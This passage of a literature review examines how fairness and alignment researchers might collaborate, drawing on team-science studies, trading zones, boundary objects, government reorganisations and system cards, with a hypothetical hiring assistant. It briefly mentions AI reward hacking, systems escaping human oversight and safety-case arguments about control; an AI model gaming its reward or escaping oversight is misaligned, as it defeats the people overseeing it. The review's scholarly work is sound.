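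The slow start also has several possible explanations. The centres had to set up training and administration, they employed more junior investigators, and their members needed to develop a shared language. The study can't separate the effects of these factors, and the grants weren't assigned at random. It also counts papers and co-authors, neither of which shows that any single result combined the disciplines.

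There is little newer work on outcomes. *Integrated clinical research ensembles* (2025) describes clinical research teams that organised themselves on team-science principles and whose members then published more, including those who already published a lot. The increase came almost as soon as the teams formed, which the study attributes to members having learned to work together while applying for funding. But research usually takes a long time to publish, so some of the early papers may well have come from projects already under way. The teams had also won a competition for funding, and committees tend to choose people whose work is going well, so members might have published more anyway.

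### Coordination and integration

Most of these studies measure how much a team produces, but a joint project on reward specification needs to produce something neither side could have made alone. In *To advance translational science, remove these roadblocks to studying team knowledge integration*, Laursen, AtKisson and colleagues (2025) argue that research on medical teams has concentrated on coordinating tasks and has not established whether or when coordination leads people to combine their knowledge. Clear roles and good project management may help a team finish its work on time without changing anyone's ideas.

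They also doubt that researchers know how to recognise integration when it happens. One analyst might examine the arguments in a meeting transcript and another how the ideas connect, but the theory is too undeveloped to establish whether either analysis would show that people had reasoned together. Theirs is a position paper with no new data, but the criticism also applies to the larger studies. Cummings and Kiesler's outcomes and Hall and colleagues' publication counts could both rise in a co-acting team, whose members share a grant but research and publish separately.

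### What this implies for fairness and alignment researchers

Fairness and alignment researchers usually work at different institutions as well as in different disciplines. Many fairness researchers work at universities, while much of the catastrophic-risk literature comes from companies and independent laboratories. If the results from the National Science Foundation projects carry over, the institutional gap may hinder a joint team at least as much as the disciplinary one. In that case, a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher at the same university would be a better first collaboration to try than an equally talented pair split between a university and an AI company.

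In a later paper on organisation theory, Cummings and Kiesler give examples of institutional gaps. One university teaches in semesters and another in quarters, or one has an office that must evaluate intellectual property and the other doesn't. Accounting rules and legal barriers stopped one researcher they interviewed from moving a piece of equipment to a partner university on the same project. For an AI project, the equivalent might be a rule that keeps a reward model on the company's servers or job applications on the university's.

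It would help to know whether rules like these or physical distance cause most of the problems, because the remedies differ. Travel money helps with distance but not with data agreements. Counting universities doesn't separate the two effects. The slides for *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (2010) treat the effect of institutional differences as an open question and list some that could matter: which journals count as the best, who is named first on a paper, and whether promotion rewards interdisciplinary work.

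Collaboration between a university and a company could be harder than collaboration between two universities. The National Research Council points out that academic scientists are rewarded for publications and industry scientists for meeting business targets. An academic might need a paper on the hiring assistant's failures for a job application, while the company might prefer to fix them quietly.

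The disciplinary gap is harder to estimate. Some fairness and alignment researchers trained in the same machine-learning departments and cite the same technical papers, so their joint work might hardly count as interdisciplinary by Leahey and colleagues' measure. Adding a sociologist or an employment lawyer would make the work considerably more interdisciplinary by that measure, and probably slower. But none of these studies examined whether team members thought each other's problems deserved attention. Chemists and engineers may struggle with each other's vocabulary without thinking the other field is a distraction. The general results therefore probably overstate how well teams drawn from the more hostile parts of the two communities would do.

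A joint AI project that started as slowly as the tobacco centres could have little to show by the end of a two-year grant, and the models it studied might be out of date by then. A small team would have less to set up than a national network of centres, so its delay should be shorter, but no study gives a figure.

### Teams that include AI agents

Nearly all this evidence predates AI agents that could do much of a team's work. Cummings and Kiesler studied projects from the late 1990s and early 2000s, and the tobacco centres closed in 2009. Communication technology has improved a great deal since, but distance still seems to matter. The National Academies describe a 2024 study by Gibbs and colleagues of more than 48,000 information-technology professionals at a company in India. When they moved from the office to working at home during the pandemic, they submitted as many ideas as before,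 but the ideas were worse on average. Under the hybrid arrangements that followed, they submitted fewer ideas.

The National Academies' report now looks dated on AI. It mainly covers using AI to draft reports and write basic analysis code, and suggests that people may eventually see AI agents as teammates. It calls for research on how such tools affect scientific teams. None of the outcome studies described here compared teams that used agents with teams that did not.

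AI agents would probably reduce some difficulties of joint work more than others. A fairness researcher could ask an agent to explain a reward model's training code or to run an experiment that once needed a specialist colleague, which should make another field's methods quicker to learn. That might speed up joint work, or it might remove the need for a colleague from the other field. Agents would probably help less with data sharing, because an agent can draft an agreement on sharing job applicants' data but the university and the company still have to sign it.

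## Why do so many joint projects never combine their work?

Researchers can share a grant and still work separately. Balakrishnan, Kiesler and colleagues interviewed 55 researchers about 52 funded interdisciplinary projects for *Research Team Integration* (2011). In half of the projects, the members never combined their work. Kiesler and Cummings, who ran the surveys of multi-university projects, also worked on this study.

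### Three levels of joint work

Twenty-six of the project teams (50%) were co-acting and shared little more than a grant. Eight (15%) were coordinated, meaning members did separate pieces of work and made them fit together. The other 18 (35%) were integrated.

A 1967 idea from the organisation theorist James Thompson helps explain the difference. He wrote that people who work together can depend on one another in three ways. In pooled dependence, each person adds a separate piece to a total. In sequential dependence, one person needs another's output before starting. In reciprocal dependence, each person's results change what the others do next. These correspond roughly to co-acting, coordinated and integrated teams.

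Suppose a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher get a grant to study the hiring assistant. If one audits it for bias against career gaps while the other looks for reward hacking, their dependence is pooled, and either could leave without much effect on the other's work. If the fairness researcher chooses which applications the recruiters rate and the alignment researcher trains a reward model on the ratings, late ratings delay the training, but the trained model need not affect the ratings. The dependence becomes reciprocal only if they find that training exaggerates the recruiters' bias, then rewrite the recruiters' instructions and retrain the model, perhaps revising their idea of a good candidate as they go. This takes far more meetings, so a team without a strong reason to do it will tend to return to separate work.

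The 50% figure is rough. With 55 interviews for 52 projects, nearly every classification depends on one person's memory, and a lead investigator and a doctoral student might describe the same project differently. Even if the projects were a random sample, the true share of co-acting teams could be from about 36% to 64%.

### From the proposal to the paper

Some projects were unlikely to combine their work from the proposal stage, because the researchers had added partners to satisfy a funder that wanted several disciplines. Such a partner gets a budget and a paragraph in the proposal, but may have no research question that needs the other members' help. There is no direct evidence that fairness and alignment researchers recruit each other for this reason, but it could easily happen if a funder began to require both fields.

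During the project, members tend to divide any work that can be divided. Jensen and Murthy report the same pattern in AI research in *The Shape of AI Ethics in Practice*, a poster on six teams in Good Systems, an ethical AI programme at the University of Texas at Austin. They read 449 pages of proposals and four-year reports and interviewed 30 people. One engineer said that engineers solve problems while "the social science team takes care of people". Jensen and Murthy warn against working in parallel like this and recommend that disciplines come to rely on each other. Their poster does not give the number of teams that worked in parallel, and Good Systems paid for the study of its own projects. The study is closer to the present case than research on tobacco or cybersecurity because it covers technical and social researchers building AI together, but it does not identify any of them as catastrophic-risk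 researchers.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that tenure rules and separate publication venues divided teams, because each member needed papers that counted in their own discipline. One of the Texas researchers said, "I don't get rewarded for doing the interdisciplinary work", even though it takes longer. This complaint seems to have some basis, since Leahey and colleagues found that scientists publish less when they combine distant fields.

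It is well documented that fairness and alignment researchers publish in separate venues. A FAccT paper may do little for someone whose colleagues mainly read preprints and LessWrong, and a widely read blog post may do nothing for someone seeking tenure. The doctoral student who told Bo and colleagues of a plan to disguise sociotechnical research in a thesis offers some direct testimony about incentives. But that student was adapting to one field's rewards and had no joint project at stake. Nobody has followed a team from the two communities through to publication to see whether these incentives split it.

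Some co-acting teams considered themselves successful, and they may have been right. Two good papers, one on bias and one on reward hacking, are a reasonable result for a grant if the questions are separate. But if the funder wanted to know whether training harder against the score widens the gap between groups of applicants, the papers fall short because neither would address that question.

Fam and O'Rourke, who study interdisciplinary research, listed six ways in which a project can fail in a 2019 essay:

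- It never gets started.
- It lacks the right people.
- It misses its original objectives.
- Its members fail to anticipate important differences among themselves.
- It does not integrate their perspectives.
- Its results do not support its hypotheses.

A project can avoid the other five and still not integrate anything. Fam and O'Rourke also use "failure" only when a team tries to carry out a substantial plan, such as writing a paper together, and cannot. A team that never planned a joint paper has not failed by their standard, which may be why some co-acting teams were satisfied.

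### A more hopeful result

A newer study seems to contradict the idea that teams usually split up after winning a grant. *Post-award grant collaboration*, by Basore, Mohammed and colleagues, followed 58 small teams that won exploratory cybersecurity grants from the US National Science Foundation between 2013 and 2019. The grants lasted two years and averaged about $219,000. Of the 61 combinations of team members who went on to produce something together, 87% crossed disciplines. The abstract presents this as a share of investigators, stating that nearly 90% "chose to collaborate across disciplines".

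That overstates the result, because every team included more than one discipline and 59% had only two investigators. If a psychologist and a computer scientist are the whole team, anything they write together has to cross disciplines. Basore and colleagues also counted only what teammates produced with each other, so if the psychologist went back to writing with psychologists outside the team, those papers would not appear in the figures.

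Of the 58 teams, 43 produced at least one joint presentation, publication or further grant, and 15 produced none. That success rate is higher than Balakrishnan and colleagues' result might suggest, but the two studies measured different things. In this study, a single conference poster was enough to count, and two people can share a poster without combining their ideas. Small teams may also find it easier to stay together. The study doesn't show whether earlier collaboration helps, because its figures conflict. It reports that 92% of the 25 or so teams with earlier joint work continued, but also that 60% of the 15 unproductive teams had worked together before. Those nine teams would mean that only about 64% continued.

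Basore and colleagues also interviewed 33 of the investigators. Only five of the 46 obstacles they recorded concerned a lack of interest in the project or in other disciplines. Another 21 involved differences between the people on the project, and 20 involved circumstances such as money, time and distance. Since 78% of those invited did not take part, the interviews probably underrepresent people who had lost interest.

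### Different standards of proof

Some of those differences were about words. To a computer scientist on one of these teams, a "model" could be a simulation, while to a psychologist it was a set of proposed relationships between variables. People can clear up a misunderstanding like this in a few minutes once they notice it. It is harder to agree on what would show that a claim is true.

*Making problems* (Moats, Holtrop and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Kaltenbrunner of a project between computer scientists and humanities scholars. The project kept running into trouble until each side explained the parts of its research process to the other, including what it meant by a research question and by quality. Moats and colleagues met a related problem in their focus groups with AI ethics researchers. One participant recalled asking people to define some overused terms, and a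 social scientist replying that the terms should stay open so that everyone could connect with them. For the first participant, that ended the discussion. Another participant, also a social scientist, was annoyed by the story and answered that finding out where terms are unclear is part of the work. The two participants disagreed about how to deal with disagreement, and a shared glossary would not have helped because one of them didn't want to start there.

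The same difficulty could arise over the hiring assistant. A fairness researcher might treat interviews with 20 rejected applicants as good evidence, because these can reveal harm that no benchmark covers. An alignment researcher might want thousands of test runs and a controlled comparison. The alignment researcher might also see a failure in an artificial test as a warning about more capable systems, while the fairness researcher might ask whom it has hurt. They would then have trouble agreeing on when their paper was finished.

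This is only a plausible case, as no study has documented such a dispute in a team drawn from both communities. It also doesn't apply to everyone, since many fairness researchers are computer scientists who run the same kinds of experiments as their alignment colleagues. The sharper disagreement might be between a statistician and an ethnographer who both study fairness.

### Who defines the problem

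A team has to decide what it is studying before it can argue about proof. Moats and colleagues describe in unusual detail how this happened in their project, which began in 2020. They came from sociology, law, philosophy, computer science, anthropology and the study of science, and none of them took part as a catastrophic-risk researcher. They wanted to map the field of AI ethics from its publications.

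The researchers' first search, for papers that mentioned both artificial intelligence and ethics, returned only 1,287 papers, which seemed far too few. Some wanted to follow citations, and others wanted to respect the names that communities gave themselves. They eventually made two lists of terms, one for AI and one for ethics, scored each term from 1 to 5, and kept the 5,455 papers that scored at least 5 on both lists.

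On the ethics list, "fair" scored 4, "discrimination" 3 and "bias" 2, while "risk" scored 3 and "safety" 1. If each term counts once, an abstract that mentions discrimination and bias reaches the threshold of 5, while one that mentions risk and safety scores only 4. The list was defensible for a map of AI ethics, but a joint team that used it to choose background reading would leave out much of the catastrophic-risk literature before its members had argued about what to include. Moats and colleagues themselves noted that each way of drawing the boundary favoured some people and disciplines over others.

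They also found that they had only seemed to agree on a goal. Everyone wanted useful maps of the field, but when David Moats admitted that he could not make one that "works", Ludo Waltman asked what he meant. Moats wanted to see camps in conflict, a habit from studying arguments on social media, and Waltman wanted broad patterns. The misunderstanding came out partly because Tjitske Holtrop, an anthropologist, could ask awkward questions at a technical meeting she would not normally have attended.

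The Texas teams' aims changed more quietly. Their proposals promised AI that would benefit "everyone", but the teams concentrated on human safety, which was close at hand and measurable, and found data ownership and police surveillance harder to address. In Good Systems' *Meaning, Making and Machine Learning* (2025), Jensen describes this as broad frameworks that "become bounded" as projects go on. Moats and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a project to improve access to government services turns into one that maximises clicks on a government web page. An alignment researcher would call clicks a badly specified reward, although here the team is pursuing it rather than an AI system.

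Fairness and alignment researchers could easily make the same mistake with the hiring assistant. Both might sign a proposal for a "trustworthy" assistant, with the fairness researchers meaning that rejected applicants can contest the decision and the alignment researchers meaning that the assistant does not deceive its users. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison of the two literatures shows that researchers can use the same label while asking different questions, but it does not show that this has broken up a joint team.

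Moats and colleagues think a team should sometimes leave such differences in place at the start. Each of the four turning points in their project came from a clash between ways of working and led them to revise the question. Their aim changed from describing the field to provoking better arguments within it. They also point out that settling definitions first favours disciplines that reason from first principles over those that build up concepts from observation.

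Their experience only partly supports this. They judged their own disagreements to be productive, and they had no comparison team. For most of them the project was part-time and informal, without deadlines or promised results, and they trusted one another by the time they argued about the maps. Focus group participants, who had less time and no stake in the project, mostly complained about the same kind of maps. A joint team with a two-year grant would be somewhere between these two groups.

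### Status and group identity

Even when the question is well defined, one member can end up in a service relationship, working for the other. For example, the alignment researcher designs the reward model and then asks the fairness researcher to recruit raters or check the finished assistant for bias. By then it is too late to change what the assistant is rewarded for. The roles can also be reversed, as when a sociologist leads the study and treats the alignment researcher as the person who writes the code.

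Basore and colleagues use earlier theory to explain why this might happen. People who identify strongly with their discipline may find it harder to accept methods from outside it. Academics also often rank "hard" sciences above "soft" ones, so a psychologist may avoid asking an engineer a basic question for fear of confirming a low opinion of psychology. Basore and colleagues did not test these predictions, but one person they interviewed hinted at the problem by describing feeling valued by an engineer "in a way that I was surprised", which suggests that this person had expected less.

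The direct evidence of hostility between fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers, like the complaint to Bo and colleagues about the safety side's money, is about the two communities as a whole. People who volunteer for a joint project probably think better of the other side than most of their colleagues do. No study has observed how such a team divides authority, but whoever brings the money will probably have more say over the research question, and at present that would often be the catastrophic-risk side.

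### Governments that divide the subjects

Governments impose some of these divisions on researchers. In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, assigned bias to other work in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge (Kyle, 2025). The institute would study weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and Kyle added that ministers had to consider risks from "the models themselves".

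It is less clear how much the institute's work changed. Kyle's written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) presented the new name as a better description of what the team's priorities had always been. If so, the government was making an existing division official. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* treated the renaming as a real change and quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society.

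The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In October 2026 it was evaluating the newest models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and ministers were considering how a cybersecurity bill could cover AI systems that escape human oversight. A study of whether the hiring assistant games its score could plausibly fit this remit, but a study of whether the assistant discriminates against people with career gaps would have to find another sponsor, even if it used the same reward model and data.

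The US government moved away from the vocabulary of both communities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) changed its agreement with scientists who worked with the US AI Safety Institute. Smith (2025) reports in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* that the earlier agreement had encouraged them to look for discrimination in what models produce. The new one removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the expected skills and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". The AI Safety Institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

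In July 2025 the White House also told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), misinformation and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk. That guidance, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), covers both subjects, listing safety and the management of harmful bias among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST still publishes the 2023 text, with a note that it is being revised.

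In May 2026, NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations, and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption. One of its six new task groups has "bias" in its name, but it aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. Another will develop tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI in general, which could include some work on fairness. It is hard to say what joint work this reorganisation might have interrupted, because NIST had never published records of the old consortium's meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

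Cuts to research grants pose a more direct threat to fairness work. The National Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled grants to University of California researchers that they considered related to DEI. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the federal government's appeal, leaving in place a ruling that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). Lower courts ordered the government to restore roughly a billion dollars in grants, according to LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies on UC researchers* (2026). The case covers only University of California researchers, and the Supreme Court's refusal to hear it did not settle the question for anyone else.

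These decisions are direct evidence that governments have separated the subjects or made one of them riskier to study, but nobody has measured their effect on joint projects. An alignment researcher elsewhere in the country might reasonably hesitate to share a federal grant with a colleague whose half of the work could lose its funding. The two could describe their experiment as a test of reliability instead, but the question about discrimination would no longer be a stated aim of the project, and it would be the easiest part to drop if they ran short of time.

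## How can groups that disagree still do technical work together?

Moats and colleagues left some of their disagreements open and thought this improved their project. Historians and sociologists of science have described larger cases, in which physicists built radar with engineers and zoologists built a museum collection with help from fur trappers. These scholars call a setting for such work a trading zone, and something that several groups share there a boundary object. Both terms have become popular in writing about AI, where people sometimes use them for almost any contact between fields.

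### Building radar

The historian Peter Galison set out the idea of a trading zone in *Trading Zone*, a chapter from a 1997 book on particle physics. Anthropologists had observed that two groups can agree on how to exchange things while disagreeing about what the things mean. In Colombia's Cauca Valley, landowners saw money as neutral capital that could grow into more money. Some peasants hid a banknote in one hand during a child's baptism, believing the note would receive the baptism and later come back to its owner with other notes. Despite these different beliefs, a peasant could buy eggs in a landowner's shop without any trouble.

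In the early 1900s, physicists who disagreed about what an electron's mass was still agreed on a test. Hendrik Lorentz, Max Abraham, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein had incompatible theories. Experimenters measured how electric and magnetic fields bent the paths of fast electrons, and all four theorists accepted that the results could count against them. Lorentz thought at one point that the results had refuted his theory. Einstein doubted that the experimenter had done the work properly but did not dispute its relevance.

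Galison's main example is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which opened in late 1940 to develop radar. Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, writes that its physicists and electrical engineers could barely communicate at first. The physicists' equations for electromagnetic fields were too complicated to solve for real equipment. The engineers' methods, which came from telephones and radio, failed because microwaves are about as long as the components of an ordinary circuit, so the energy leaks away.

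The physicist Julian Schwinger and his group began by deriving practical rules from the field equations. Later they borrowed the "equivalent circuit", which engineers already used for loudspeakers. They treated a complicated metal cavity as a black box and replaced it, on paper, with a few ordinary components that would have the same effect on a signal. Engineers could then calculate with familiar algebra instead of solving the field equations each time. Galison describes the result as a shared language, with vocabulary from the physicists and grammar from the engineers.

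Linguists call a simplified language used for trade a pidgin. It becomes a creole when children grow up speaking it and it can serve every purpose. Galison applies both words to science. The physicists and engineers started with a few shared terms and procedures. By the end of the war they had a new field, microwave physics, in which students could train without first joining either group.

A shared language can also be small. In the early 1960s, James Bjorken and Sidney Drell set out to write a textbook on quantum field theory and ended up with two volumes. The first gave experimenters rules for calculating particle collisions, and the second justified those rules for theorists. Even the central mathematical symbol had different meanings in the two books, but readers of either one could work out how a photon recoils from an electron. An alignment researcher might write a similar guide for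 fairness colleagues, with rules for reading a reward model's scores but without the theory behind the training.

The radar laboratory had advantages that a joint AI project would probably lack. The war gave everyone the same urgent goal, and the laboratory employed 3,900 people by the end. Physicists and engineers sat at neighbouring desks, which one physicist thought essential because seminars were too shallow and nobody read the written reports. Galison also speculates that a shared language lasts longer when three or more groups use it, because no single group can then absorb it into its own language.

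Shared languages can also reflect unequal power. Some pidgins began when a dominant group offered others a simplified version of its own language, and at the radar laboratory the vocabulary came from the physicists, who had more power. If the catastrophic-risk side pays for a joint project, its terms may well become the common ones, and "bias" may come to be treated as a kind of misspecified reward.

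### Voluntary and forced trade

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans and the psychologist Michael Gorman thought that Galison had described only one kind of trading zone. In 2007 they published a scheme that sorts trading zones by whether the cultures merge and how much coercion brings them together, and they return to it in *Trading zones revisited* (2017).

| | The cultures merge | The cultures stay separate |
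|---|---|---|
| **Mostly voluntary** | Interlanguage: chemists and biologists create biochemistry | Fractionated: zoologists and amateur collectors share specimens |
| **Mostly forced** | Subversive: a fast-food chain displaces local cooking | Enforced: galley slaves row a ship |

In a fractionated zone, each group shares only a small part of its way of working, such as an object or a vocabulary. In an enforced zone, one side does not need to understand the purpose of the work. A galley slave, for example, can pull an oar without knowing that it moves a ship. The radar laboratory is hard to classify because its members cooperated willingly, but it took a war to bring them together.

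Work on the hiring assistant could lead to any of the four zones. Fairness and alignment researchers might develop a joint speciality with its own students, or keep their separate careers and share one set of rated applications. A company might instead pay a fairness researcher for 5,000 labelled applications without explaining their use. Or fairness researchers might gradually adopt the language of rewards and stop asking who designed the job, which would be a subversive zone even if nobody intended it.

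In 2017, Collins and colleagues added four ways of working across fields. Three of their examples come from or near the physics of gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. Before the first detection, the physicists needed astronomers to point telescopes at possible sources, so they sent a few members to spend time with astronomers and learn how they thought. These "ambassadors" could then tell their own group how the astronomers would react to a proposal. In "referred expertise", people trained in one field move to another and bring their knowledge with them, as some astrophysicists did.

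The third way is to buy a "deliverable". Someone can install a seismometer to a given specification without knowing that it will help physicists discard false signals. This works only if the buyer can specify the product in advance. Collins and colleagues learned this when they hired a software firm, expecting it to adapt the program as it came to understand their research. The firm built what the contract described and charged extra for anything else, and the researchers eventually employed their own programmer.

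Their fourth addition is the multidisciplinary project, in which many contributors each deliver a part and nobody tries to understand the others. They expect such projects to fail unless a manager can talk to every field involved, and they complain that funders assume the parts will fit together. They had no example of this type, but their pessimism is consistent with Balakrishnan and colleagues' finding that half of the funded teams they studied never combined their work.

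A team cannot specify in advance what to reward. An alignment team that orders a "bias check" for its reward model may get what it asked for and then discover that the problem was in the recruiters' instructions. If the software lesson carries over, the team would do better to bring a fairness researcher onto the team than to order a specific piece of work from one.

### Learning to speak another field's language

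Ambassadors and recruits both need interactional expertise, the ability to speak a field's language well enough to discuss its work without being able to do it. Collins and Evans call the ability to do the work contributory expertise. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) summarise the lower levels. Someone with "beer-mat knowledge" of chess, for example, knows how a bishop moves but can't play the game. The next level is popular understanding, followed by knowledge from reading the field's own papers. Someone who has read the papers may still not know what specialists consider important.

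A fairness researcher could therefore read every paper on reward hacking and still not know which results alignment researchers have stopped believing. People usually learn this in conversation, and Collins (2004) argues in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that conversation can teach them a lot. He argues that although a language depends on what its speakers do with their bodies, an individual can learn it without doing those things.

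The test for this ability is a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, as the title of Evans and Collins's *Interactional expertise and the imitation game* (2010) suggests. A judge from the field questions two hidden people, one who practises in the field and one who only knows its language. If judges can't tell them apart, the second person has interactional expertise. Collins, who had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, took such a test. *Nature* reported in 2006 that nine researchers in the field compared his answers with a physicist's. Seven were unsure which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

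The case of one exceptionally well-prepared sociologist doesn't show how long others would need. Critics also doubt that the category is clear. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) object that Collins puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. A researcher who has attended a few workshops on the other side should probably not count as an interactional expert.

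A joint team could run the test with few resources. Alignment researchers might ask what would happen to the hiring assistant if the team loosened the penalty for drifting, then try to tell a fairness colleague's answer from a fellow alignment researcher's. Fairness researchers could do the same with a question about who should be able to contest a rejection. Nobody seems to have tried this with the two communities. Participants would now have to answer in person, because a language model could write convincing replies for them.

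### The zoology museum

Groups can also cooperate without learning each other's language if they share the right objects. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Annie Alexander, a wealthy collector, founded the museum in 1908 to preserve a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Joseph Grinnell, its director, wanted evidence for his theories about how the environment limits where species live. The university wanted money and prestige. Trappers wanted to sell skins, and Alexander complained that they broke the skulls by hitting animals on the head.

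Grinnell gave them precise rules for preserving an animal and recording where and when they had caught it, rather than trying to win them over to his theories. Amateurs could follow these rules without knowing any evolutionary theory, so he could tell them how to do the work without arguing about why it mattered. The rules had to be strict enough for scientists but not so strict that they spoiled the amateurs' camping trips. People with no interest in the museum's aims, including the trappers, worked for pay.

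The groups also came to rely on what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way yet stay recognisably the same. They are loosely structured when the groups use them together and much more tightly structured when a single group uses them. Star and Griesemer found four types and did not think the list was complete.

| Type | What it is | Example at the museum |
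|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | The stored specimens |
| Ideal type | A description too general to match any one case exactly | The concept of a species |
| Coincident boundaries | One outline with different contents for each group | Maps of California, with campsites for collectors and ecological zones for biologists |
| Standardised form | The same form for people working far apart | The record that collectors completed for each animal |

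The museum had a rich founder who could hire and fire its staff. Star and Griesemer admit that they say more about her and Grinnell than about the collectors, so they may have missed people who gave up or felt exploited. But the case shows that a scientific project can last for decades without its members agreeing on why they are doing it.

### What makes a boundary object

Other scholars soon used the term for anything that people interpret in different ways. Star objected to this in *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010). Her concept had three parts, according to the paper's abstract, and many users had kept only the first, flexible interpretation. The second was that the object's structure should suit the information and working arrangements the groups need. The third was that groups move back and forth between the loose common version and their own more detailed ones. At the museum, a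 collector's rough location became a point on Grinnell's ecological map, and Grinnell's theories in turn affected what collectors had to record.

Administrators and regulators can stop this movement. Star warns, in a passage quoted by Samuel Moore, that they often try to control it and make the loose and detailed versions equivalent. For example, if a regulator fixed the contents of every AI audit, developers might complete each audit perfectly while researchers lost the chance to change what it covered.

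Most new projects don't have a stable shared object yet. Charlotte Lee, who studies collaborative work, introduced the term "boundary negotiating artifacts" for drafts, sketches and other things that people use while still working out what to share. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes software built for this purpose in the European Union's regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Users match legal requirements to tests, run the tests and discuss the results on a shared screen. The discussion matters because 99% accuracy in spotting objects may be acceptable for a security camera but not for a car that has to avoid pedestrians. The researchers have not yet evaluated the tool with users.

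The first draft of the recruiters' rating instructions for the hiring assistant would be a negotiating artifact. The fairness researcher might cross out "strong career history" and the alignment researcher might ask what the recruiters should reward instead. If they settle on a version that both keep using and revising, it may become a boundary object.

### When a shared object hides a conflict

Paul Carlile, who studies product development, distinguished three kinds of boundary between groups in work published in 2002 and 2004. At a syntactic boundary, people lack common terms, and it is enough to agree on them and pass information across. At a semantic boundary, they use the same terms with different meanings and have to learn what the others mean. At a pragmatic boundary, one group's solution creates problems for the other, so somebody has to give up or change something. In designing a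 car, for example, engineers may want a bigger engine that would not fit under the low bonnet the stylists want. Both sides already understand this conflict, so defining their terms would not resolve it.

The hiring assistant has all three. "Bias" can mean a constant term in a neural network or unfair treatment, and that confusion is easy to clear up. "Harm" is harder, because one researcher may mean a rejected applicant and another a system that escapes control. Deciding whether to publish the assistant's failures or fix them quietly involves a conflict of interest, which sharing a dataset won't remove.

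A shared document can make such a conflict harder to see. Using the example of archaeological reports, Isto Huvila argued in 2011 that making a boundary object always involves one group exercising some power over others. The finished report may look neutral to a reader who never learns what its writers left out. The recruiters' ratings could hide a conflict in the same way if rejected applicants had no part in them, even if both research teams were happy with the data.

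Trying to create a shared object can also expose conflict. Zack Kertcher and Erica Coslor studied the early years of grid computing, which links many distant computers to work on one problem. They found that the period before the shared technology settled was especially frustrating, because people had to negotiate directly across disciplines and could not yet work separately on their own parts. A joint AI team that begins with a long argument over rating instructions may therefore be at a normal early stage, but it may also be about to fail, and the studies do not offer a way to tell which.

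### Data and model documentation

Star's concept, strictly applied, excludes much of what AI researchers call a boundary object. It requires that several groups use the object in their own work, that the object carry something they need from one another, and that they adapt it as they go. Dataset documentation comes close to meeting these requirements. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe structured dataset summaries that they designed at Google as boundary objects. They made 22 cards with 12 teams at one large technology company and developed a template covering 31 aspects of a dataset.

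An engineer can use a card to decide whether a dataset suits a new model, and a reviewer who never handles the data can use it to look for problems. Some teams changed their own work as a result. They began to ask why so many values in a dataset were unknown, or realised that they needed to agree on what their labels meant. At least by their designers' account, then, people do use the cards in their work, and the cards resemble the museum's standardised forms.

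That doesn't make them a shared object for fairness and alignment research. The teams consisted of software engineers, research scientists, data analysts and programme managers, and Pushkarna and colleagues do not identify any of them as working in either field.

Model documentation more plausibly reaches both communities. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues presented "model cards" at the fairness conference in 2019. Leading AI companies now publish much longer "system cards" with their new models, which cover bias as well as dangerous capabilities. Each community can find and cite the chapter it needs, as it would use a repository. But the company writes the document, and outside readers can't add to it or ask for another test. The chapters may also be no better connected than those of a multidisciplinary report. They would be better connected if, say, a result in the bias chapter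 led the company's alignment researchers to retrain a reward model.

### Bias benchmarks in safety reports

Some system cards include scores on BBQ, a 2022 benchmark that tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. Developers use the score to show that they have checked for bias, and fairness researchers can use it to compare or criticise models. The groups share some work in this case, because one runs questions that another wrote.

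However, the exchange is mostly one-way, since a developer can download the benchmark's questions, run them and publish the result without speaking to anyone who studies discrimination. In Collins and colleagues' terms, the benchmark is closer to a deliverable than to a shared object. It would meet Star's conditions if the developer shared the model's puzzling answers with the benchmark's makers and they revised the questions together. Whether the score measures bias well is a separate question, since groups can also exchange a poor measure.

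### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice comes from older industries. US nuclear regulators, for instance, expect the designers of a new reactor to show that its core would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed that AI developers could argue that a system is incapable of serious harm, that people can control it, or that it is trustworthy.

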